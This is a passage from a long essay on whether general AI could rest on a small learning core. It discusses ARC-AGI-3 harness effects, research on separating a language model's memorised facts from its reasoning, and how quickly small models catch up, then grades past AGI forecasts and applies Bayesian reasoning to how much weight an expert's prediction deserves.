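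Other models show the same pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol.

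Harness effects make it harder to measure a learning core. The adapter, a modest amount of ordinary code, raised a score from 63% to nearly 100% without adding parameters or knowledge of the games. That supports the idea that a few missing mechanisms, such as a good working memory, can matter more than scale. It also means that a parameter count can leave out part of the system that does the learning. But the adapter is useful only because Astra's hidden reasoning is worth keeping, and nobody has shown that it would help a very small model as much.

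ARC Prize reports both scores and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That requirement seems a little strict, since a person who had to rely on written notes after every move would also play badly.

### Astra's notes

ARC Prize found that Astra had developed a shorthand for each game in its notes, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In one note, Astra used about half a dozen words and numbers to plan three changes to the lengths of coloured mechanisms. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote small programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

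Supporters of program synthesis can point out that the system handled an unfamiliar world the way they have long described, by building a short symbolic model, testing it and using it to plan. Supporters of large neural networks can answer that a big enough network came up with both the shorthand and the search without anyone designing them.

The second reading fits the facts better, at least on the question of size. In the terms of Chollet's 2019 paper, the notes are a skill program and Astra is the intelligent system that produced it. The shortness of the notes doesn't show how large a system was needed to write them, just as the shortness of Newton's laws doesn't show how large a brain was needed to find them. The notes do suggest that unfamiliar games have short descriptions, and a small core would depend on that. They would be much stronger evidence for a small core if a small network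 had written them. Frieder's system keeps similar files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and it scored 75.56% on the games' public leaderboard, but it uses a 176-billion-parameter model.

Astra also learned from less experience than people did. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical human player. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. But the count includes only actions taken in the game, not what Astra learned in training, so it is still unclear how efficient Astra is by Chollet's definition of intelligence.

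### Where a language model keeps its facts

Karpathy's version of the small core depends on separating a language model's thinking from its memory. Researchers have begun to measure how much of that memory could be removed.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion-parameter model can hold 450 MB, less than a quarter of its 2 GB file size but more than 1,000 times the size of 10,000 lines of code. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could hold about 32 GB, but it was trained on some 60 TB of text. It can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of that text, so the rest of its ability has to come from patterns that apply to many texts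 at once.

Capacity doesn't show how much of a real model consists of memorised text, or whether that text can be removed. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They worked out how much a model's error rises, on average over many texts, when its weights move slightly in a given direction. The error rises steeply in directions that many texts depend on, but stays almost flat in a direction that matters only for one memorised passage, because the other texts don't depend on it. They removed the flat directions and tested what was left.

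The edited model could recite only about 3% of the passages it had memorised. It reasoned logically and answered questions about a supplied text about as well as before. It got worse at recalling facts without a text, as Karpathy would expect. It also got worse at arithmetic, which is harder for him to explain, since most people would call arithmetic thinking. The model may have been relying on something like memorised times tables.

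This result falls between Karpathy's view and that of Agüera y Arcas, who doubts that a clean split is possible. Some memory can be removed without damaging reasoning, but the boundary between the two isn't where a person would draw it. The edited model also had as many parameters as the original, so the experiment doesn't show how small the remaining part could be.

Other researchers have built the separation in from the start. In *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories* (2025), Pouransari and colleagues at Apple gave a 160-million-parameter model access to a bank of 4.6 billion further parameters, of which it used 18 million at a time, selected to suit the text. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one more than twice its size, but the bank was nearly 30 times as large as the model itself.

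DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) added a table that a model can use to look up common short phrases. The new model scored 3.4 points higher on a test of knowledge and 5 points higher on a test of reasoning than a model with the same number of parameters that used the same amount of computation. DeepSeek attributes the gains to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for harder work. This is good evidence for Karpathy's claim that memory gets in the way of thinking. But the best results came from moving only about a fifth to a quarter of the capacity into the table, and performance fell when more was moved.

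### How quickly small models catch up

Small models keep matching the large ones of a year or two before. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured this by estimating how many parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to equal a new model's test scores, then dividing by the new model's parameter count. They call the result capability density. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months.

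Going from a trillion parameters to a billion means halving the size about ten times. At that rate, a billion-parameter model would match today's trillion-parameter models in about 35 months, near the end of 2029. This extrapolation is not very reliable. A billion parameters can't store as much as a trillion, so the trend has to stop on tests of knowledge, though it might continue on tests of reasoning, and nobody knows how far.

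OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing per puzzle. ARC Prize lists the same score for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in August 2026, 20 months later. OpenAI never published o3's size, so the ratio between the two models' sizes is unknown.

Part of this progress comes from distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) measures its effect by comparing two trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, so it had to discover good reasoning for itself, and it scored 47% on a hard mathematics exam. The other was trained on solutions written by the 671-billion-parameter R1 and scored 72.6% on the same exam.

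The second model reasons better, but it learned that kind of reasoning from a much larger model. Its 32 billion parameters were enough to hold the reasoning, which doesn't mean they would have been enough to discover it. A distilled model can show how small a trained model can be, which is what Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters describes. It can't show that a small system could have learned the same things without help. If large models stopped improving, the small ones would soon run out of better models to learn from.

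### Two hundred lines of training code

Karpathy's microgpt, from February 2026, trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python. It doesn't import a machine-learning library, so the count leaves out little more than Python itself. The 200 lines split text into symbols, define the network, calculate the gradients, update the weights and generate new text. Karpathy thinks everything else in a large company's training software is there for efficiency.

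In his example, the network trains on 32,000 first names and learns to generate plausible new ones. The table compares the network with Llama 3, using the same conversions as before.

| | Code | Parameters | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 8 KB | 4,192 | 8 KB | 228 KB |
| Llama 3, 70B version | The same basic method, with much more engineering | 70 billion | 140 GB | About 60 TB |

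Llama has about 17 million times as many weights as microgpt and was trained on more than 250 million times as much text, but the method in the code is roughly the same. Almost all of the difference between a toy that makes up names and a model that can discuss law comes from data and computing power. Training a model of Llama's size still requires further engineering, because microgpt handles one number at a time and would take impractically long.

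Chollet's 10,000 lines allow for a program 50 times as long as microgpt. The extra 9,800 lines would have to make up for a lack of training data. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and act, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the machine, but no small system so far has come close to learning a language from as few words as a child hears.

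## How past forecasts of AI turned out

No experiment has yet produced a small general learner, so a forecast that somebody will build one by 2030 depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement. People have made similar forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed.

### Collections of dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made the forecast. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed.

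Forecasts that keep placing AGI about 20 years away can be honest estimates, even though they suggest that forecasters aren't learning much and the date is conveniently near enough to interest people but too far off to check soon. If AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.5% chance of happening in any given year, the median wait stays at about 20 years until somebody makes the discovery.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert forecasts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The main clue was that their public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Their paper therefore gives no reason to think that AI researchers know as little as everyone else about when AI will arrive, though it doesn't show that they know more.

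Many of the dates also required interpretation. "Within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains that he made judgement calls and sometimes used the midpoint of a range. His list includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

AI Impacts later cleaned the data, removing duplicates and entries that seemed to come from biased sampling. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that AGI researchers seem to be more optimistic than other AI researchers. It also reports that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, probably because those who think AGI is a century away seldom bother to announce it. Forecasters' age had practically no correlation with the wait they predicted (−0.017). The data therefore don't support the old suspicion that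 people choose dates they will live to see, which would lead older forecasters to predict shorter waits.

The cleaned dataset has only six predictions from before 1980, and they were probably more optimistic than the later ones. But six people who volunteered predictions are a poor sample of the field. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted his whole survey as one prediction.

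Counting failures is also misleading because, until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed will have been wrong. When AGI arrives, a group of forecasters will turn out to be right at once. Fried reported in September that Greg Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI. If Brockman is correct, so was everyone who said between 2001 and 2011 that AGI was "15 to 25 years" away.

### The 2022 tournament

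A forecasting tournament gives better evidence, because everyone must give probabilities for the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers one that ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

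Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
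| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

If we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, the specialists' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. Four questions are a small sample, though, and they weren't independent, since better language models helped with all of them.

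The forecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the algorithm, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which extending the trend works well.

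One of the questions due to be resolved in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The AI Impacts surveys provide a longer record, because researchers in the 2016 round also estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The table gives some of their median dates, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

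| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could do it by 2023 |
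| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 |

The researchers' forecasts were roughly right for poker, a few years too late for code and essays, and 25 years too late for the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The researchers were too optimistic only about laundry, which is also the only physical task here.

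### Predictions graded in 2026

Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of their own scenario, AI 2027. They compared how far each measure had moved with how far it moved in the scenario. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 85% by mid-2025. The best models that summer scored about 75%.

The overall grade depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Grouping them by category put real progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse measures. At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 21 months after its publication in April 2025 would take about 32 months, which moves the start of its takeoff to superintelligence from early to late 2027. Because they expected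 growth in computing power and staff to slow, they put the takeoff later still, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade was arguably too harsh on how much AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project later explained that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario came out before a METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Some of the shortfall therefore came from a wrong starting point rather than slow progress. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group decided that AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario after all.

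Kokotajlo's reputation comes mostly from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in 2021. In 2025, Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the scenario read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. That is impressive for something written before ChatGPT, but Alexander also helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge.

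Other forecasters have had mixed results:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and the other four were open or too early to grade. The miss was his expectation that open-source models would fade.
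- The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Without stated probabilities it is hard to say whether 48% is good, since it depends on how bold the predictions were.
- In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* puts the true figure at about 40% of code generated and 20 to 25% of what went into production. AI does now write most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei was too early about the industry he knows best.

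### Early about AGI, late about tests

In these records, people who predicted when general intelligence would arrive have usually named dates that were too early, while panels asked how well AI would do on particular tests have recently underestimated its progress.

The first error, expecting AGI too soon, dates from the start of the field. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped to get close to AGI with a few months' work, according to a talk by Armstrong on AI prediction. Herbert Simon, who attended the conference, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

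In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly 40. Sceptics have been wrong too. Armstrong also mentions the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that AI had almost reached its limits and lost a game of chess to a computer two years later. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, but GPT-4 got this right the following year.

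Both errors can occur together because people choose tests that seem to require general intelligence, and engineers then find a way to pass them without it. Chess is the usual example. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a current version of this problem, in which models do well on clean tasks but struggle with messy ones. In one experiment, AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

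A forecaster who reacts to each new model can make both errors in turn. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely, because progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but METR's findings at Anthropic a year later supported the opposite conclusion.

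### Chollet's record

François Chollet has made more checkable claims than most people who predict a small learning core.

| Date | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | ARC-AGI-1 can measure a human-like form of general intelligence | He later described it as a very basic test |
| June 2024 | OpenAI has set AGI back by five to ten years | Nobody can check it |
| June 2024 | A solution to ARC-AGI-1 is on the critical path to AGI | Models have solved the test; the rest is open |
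| 2024 | Deep learning alone won't beat ARC-AGI | Disputed |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Correct |
| August 2025 | AGI in about five years, down from ten | Open until about 2030 |
| February 2026 | AI will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Took about seven months, or hasn't happened yet, depending on the harness |
| March 2026 | AGI at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7, around 2030 | Open |
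| September 2026 | AGI sooner than he had thought (reported, with no new year) | Cannot be scored |

François Chollet's 2024 case against language models is the hardest part to judge. His remark about OpenAI became the headline of Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, more than two years after he made it. The remark compares what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had behaved differently, so no result can confirm or refute it. He also claimed, more specifically, that deep learning would not beat ARC-AGI without something like program search.

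When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet called the result a surprising jump in ability and accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before. He also noted that it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it would do badly on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. He was right, as The Decoder reported in 2025 that o3 scored barely 1 to 2% on it.

Whether o3 proved him wrong about deep learning depends on whether it was doing a kind of program search, as he thought. OpenAI has published little about its methods, so outsiders can't settle the question. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 led to a similar argument. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI model builds symbolic models of the games, since he has campaigned for symbolic methods for nearly a decade. But if he can count a neural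 network that builds its own symbols as support for his case against neural networks, it is hard to think of a success that would have weakened that case.

Critics also accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts. In his 2019 paper, he argued that the first ARC test could measure general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons between machines and people. After o3's result, he called the test "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Both descriptions can be true, but they give very different impressions of what passing the test would mean. In his defence, ARC Prize had already said in 2024 that passing it would not amount to AGI.

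Chollet underestimated progress most clearly in his forecast for ARC-AGI-3. In February, he expected AI companies to saturate the benchmark in "about one year" and warned that scores would rise quickly if they targeted it. In September, after Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. Commenters quote these posts in a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex.

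He was counting the run with the provider adapter. No model has saturated the benchmark in the standard harness, so his original forecast of a year could still be about right by that stricter measure.

The post in that discussion doesn't mention a date for AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that he also moved his AGI forecast earlier, but gives no new year. His last definite estimate is therefore the one from March, around 2030. Since 2024 his estimates have only moved earlier, each time after a model did better than he expected.

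### Carmack, Karpathy, Legg and Kurzweil

The other well-known forecasts of AGI around 2030 are nearly all unresolved.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Open; GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AGI: mean date 2028, most likely year 2025 | Most likely year passed without agreement that AGI exists |
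| Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 | Resolves in about 13 months |
| Carmack | 2022 | Fully self-driving cars available in major cities by 1 January 2030 | Open |
| Carmack | February 2023 | 60% chance of initial success with AGI by 2030 | Open |
| Karpathy | 2012 | Computers are very far from understanding a funny photograph | No date given; models could explain such photographs by 2023 |
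| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade until agents can replace an employee or intern | Open until about 2035 |

Ray Kurzweil has the longest record of forecasts, and how accurate it looks depends heavily on who grades it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made more than a hundred predictions for 2009, and he later judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong to check them independently judged fewer than half true. A second group of volunteers rated more than half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false.

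Ray Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI has barely changed in 27 years. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The 2025 result doesn't settle the bet because it came from five-minute chats, and the bet's rules require two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass.

Shane Legg has also stuck to his date. In 2011 he gave his forecast as a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak in 2025. That distribution gives close to even odds of AGI by December 2026, so his Brier score will be about 0.25 whether or not people eventually agree that AGI existed by then. The forecast looks better than almost anything else from 2011, when few people in the field expected human-level AI in the 2020s. But he may now be predicting something easier. In 2011 he forecast human-level AGI,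 whereas he now expects only "minimal" AGI before 2028.

John Carmack's self-driving forecast is a bet with the programmer Jeff Atwood. It will probably be easier to score than his 60% forecast for AGI, because he never set out a test for "initial success" in AGI.

Andrej Karpathy made cautious forecasts in 2012 and 2025. The first was in a blog post about a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while a man weighs himself. Karpathy listed what a computer would have to understand to see why the photograph was funny, and concluded that the field was nowhere near that. He gave no date, so a computer's success 11 years later could make his forecast right or wrong. He has already changed his mind about part of his 2025 forecast. In October 2025 he said that coding agents were little help with his own project, but by January 2026 they were writing most of his code.

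### Claims that one simple principle is enough

None of these individual records is much evidence for or against Chollet's size claim, because nobody has built the compact learner yet. But other researchers have previously proposed a single, simple principle for general intelligence. Their proposals can serve as a reference class, a set of similar cases whose success rate gives a starting estimate.

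Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver in 1957. Its principle was means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make it possible by treating that as a new goal.
4. Repeat until no difference remains.

By 1969 the program had handled eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simple integrals. For each kind, a programmer had to describe the objects, the actions and the differences that each action reduced. Larger problems had too many combinations for it to search.

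Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron learned from examples. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results, and answered "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, it adjusted the weights in the direction of the right answer. When Rosenblatt and the US Navy demonstrated it, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious.

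A single perceptron can't learn to output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With weights a and b and threshold t, it must output 1 when either input alone is on, so a > t and b > t. It must output 0 when both are off, so t ≥ 0. But then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so it wrongly outputs 1 when both are on. Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but for years nobody had a good way to train them.

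The table adds four later proposals.

| Proposal | The principle | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver (1957) | Reduce the difference between the situation and the goal | Small formal puzzles |
| Perceptron (1958) | Adjust weights after each error | Failed alone; became the basis of modern networks |
| Simulated evolution, Lawrence Fogel and colleagues (1966) | Mutate simple machines and keep the best predictors | A useful method for optimisation |
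| Behaviour-based robotics, Rodney Brooks (1986) | Stack simple reflexes, with no central model of the world | Walking robots and robot vacuum cleaners |
| Cortical theory, Jeff Hawkins (2004) | Copy the one algorithm that the neocortex uses everywhere to predict its input | Software that detects anomalies in data; work continues |
| Scaling (from about 2018) | Train a simple network on ever more data with ever more computing power | Today's leading models |

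The success rate depends on which proposals belong in the class and what counts as success. The last column gives estimates from Laplace's rule of succession, because a rate of zero would be too pessimistic with so few cases. After s successes in n cases, the rule estimates the chance that the next case succeeds as (s + 1) / (n + 2).

| Rule for counting | Successes | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
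| Only AGI that nobody seriously disputes counts | 0 of 6 | 13% |
| The same, without the cortical theory and scaling, which people are still pursuing | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| The same, with the perceptron and scaling as one idea | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| A principle succeeds if the best current systems depend on it | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Brockman is right, and there were 40 more failures that people have forgotten | 1 of 46 | 4% |

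The estimates range from 4 to 38%, and the lowest may deserve more weight than it seems to, because lists of past claims leave out obscure failures. Historians remember the perceptron because its descendants succeeded, and the General Problem Solver because Newell and Simon were famous. But including every crank with a theory would push the rate close to zero and make it irrelevant to someone with Chollet's record of technical work.

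A rule that requires the inventor to have promised human-level intelligence in writing might exclude the perceptron, because the wildest predictions about it came through the Navy and the press. Chollet's own proposal is also an awkward fit, because his short program relies on a library of routines and a trained network to guide its search. He gives Ndea a 10 to 15% chance, which is near the low end of the range in the table.

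If scaling succeeds, it will only partly support the claim that AGI's learning core is small. It would show that a simple principle can be enough and that the code can be short. But the method needs far more data than a person does, so its success would not show that an efficient learner can be compact.

The perceptron's history also shows that a correct idea about how machines learn does not make a near-term forecast accurate. Rosenblatt was broadly right that a machine could learn by adjusting weights after its mistakes. But only in 2012, 54 years after his demonstration, did a deep network win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuade most of the field.

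## How much weight to give a forecaster's claim

Earlier claims that one simple principle would lead to AGI give a starting estimate of 4 to 38%, and the people now making such claims have short records. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, offers a way to combine the two:

1. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
2. Take a starting estimate for each part from a reference class.
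3. Convert the estimate to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio of the expert's testimony. This ratio is how much more likely the expert would be to say this if it were true than if it were false.
4. Check the result against what other experts think.

Chollet's prediction has at least three parts: that a very small learning core exists, that somebody will find it by about 2030, and that AGI will arrive by then, with or without it. Within the range above, 25% is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that the core exists. That estimate fits the claim only loosely, because a failed proposal rules out one principle and leaves others untried.

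A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a researcher with Chollet's background has a 45% chance of asserting that a small core exists if it does, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the assertion raises the odds to 3 to 3, a probability of 50%.

These inputs are guesses, and the 15% matters as much as the 45%. If an expert would make the same claim whether or not it was true, the claim is not evidence, however eminent the expert is.

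How the expert came to our attention also matters. Suppose there are 200 prominent AI researchers, and each has a 3% chance of asserting a small core if one exists and a 1% chance if not. If we pick one in advance and she asserts it, the likelihood ratio is 3. But the chance that at least one of the 200 asserts it is 99.8% if the core exists and 87% if it doesn't. That ratio is only 1.15, which would raise a 25% probability of a small core to 28%. Chollet, Carmack and Karpathy appear in discussions of small cores because they believe in them, so a ratio of 3 is generous for their claims.

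We should also give weight to an expert's testimony only to the extent that it reflects knowledge we haven't already considered. Someone who has already weighed the genome argument shouldn't raise their estimate again because Carmack finds it convincing.

### What a short record can show

A forecaster's track record gives a rough likelihood ratio. If their yes-or-no predictions are right with probability p, whether the true answer is yes or no, the ratio is p / (1 − p). Three correct predictions out of four suggest a p of 75% and a ratio of 3.

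Four calls are too few to take at face value. A Beta-binomial estimate corrects for this by combining the record with a prior belief about forecasters in general. The Beta(2,2) prior treats everyone as if they had already made four calls and got two right:

estimated p = (2 + hits) / (4 + calls).

If we start from a prior equivalent to two hits and two misses, a forecaster who gets three of four forecasts right has an estimated accuracy of 5/8, or 62.5%. The 90% range for their real accuracy is 34% to 87%, so they could easily be less accurate than a coin flip.

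| Record | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 1.67 | 36% |
| 12 of 16 | 75% | 70% | 2.33 | 44% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 73% | 2.67 | 47% |

Chollet's checkable claims so far include one clear success and one whose grade depends on the harness, so his record puts him near the top row at best. With so few claims, the choice of prior matters a lot. A sceptic who thinks forecasters hardly differ in skill might use a Beta(10,10) prior, which gives an estimated hit rate of only 54% after three hits in four claims.

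Related questions make a record even less informative. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, because many of them shared a cause. AI benchmarks have the same problem, since one strong model can raise several scores in the same week. If the results of n calls have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent calls. With a correlation of 0.5, four calls count as 1.6, and the corrected accuracy for three hits in four falls to 57%.

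A good record on short-term questions may also be of little help in choosing between forecasters who disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half predicted the year's benchmarks and other developments about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the long-term risks of AI and other threats.

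### Correct calls of unlikely events

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that being right when almost everyone else was wrong can be a sign of poor judgement, even though it seems to be a reason to give a forecaster extra weight. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

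In an invented example, a boom occurs in 5 of 100 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts a boom twice and is right once. A reckless one predicts 30 booms and is right four times. The careful forecaster has made five mistakes (four missed booms and one false alarm), and the reckless one has made 27. But if we know only that one of them correctly called a boom, that person is four times as likely to be the reckless forecaster as the careful one.

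*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted unusually high inflation after visiting a maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Christina Fang explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts.

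Jerker Denrell goes too far in concluding that bold successes don't indicate competence at all. If someone has made only two bold predictions and both came true, recklessness like that of the forecaster in the example is a poor explanation. We need to know how many of a forecaster's bold predictions failed, but for AI forecasters we seldom do, because people quote the successes. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario deserves more weight than most bold successes because he made many predictions in one document, so readers can check the misses too.

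The finding is a reason to lower the likelihood ratio towards 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the starting estimate unchanged. It is not evidence that a particular bold claim is false.

### Forecasters with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 people whose work involved political and economic forecasting. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

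How people thought predicted their accuracy better than their qualifications, political views or access to secret information did. The forecasters Tetlock called hedgehogs applied a single analytical tool to many subjects, kept their explanations simple, and often called things certain or impossible. They did worse than random guessing. The foxes, who drew on many sources and were much less sure of themselves, did better than chance and sometimes beat the trend rule, though not by much. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that foxes were more willing to change their minds.

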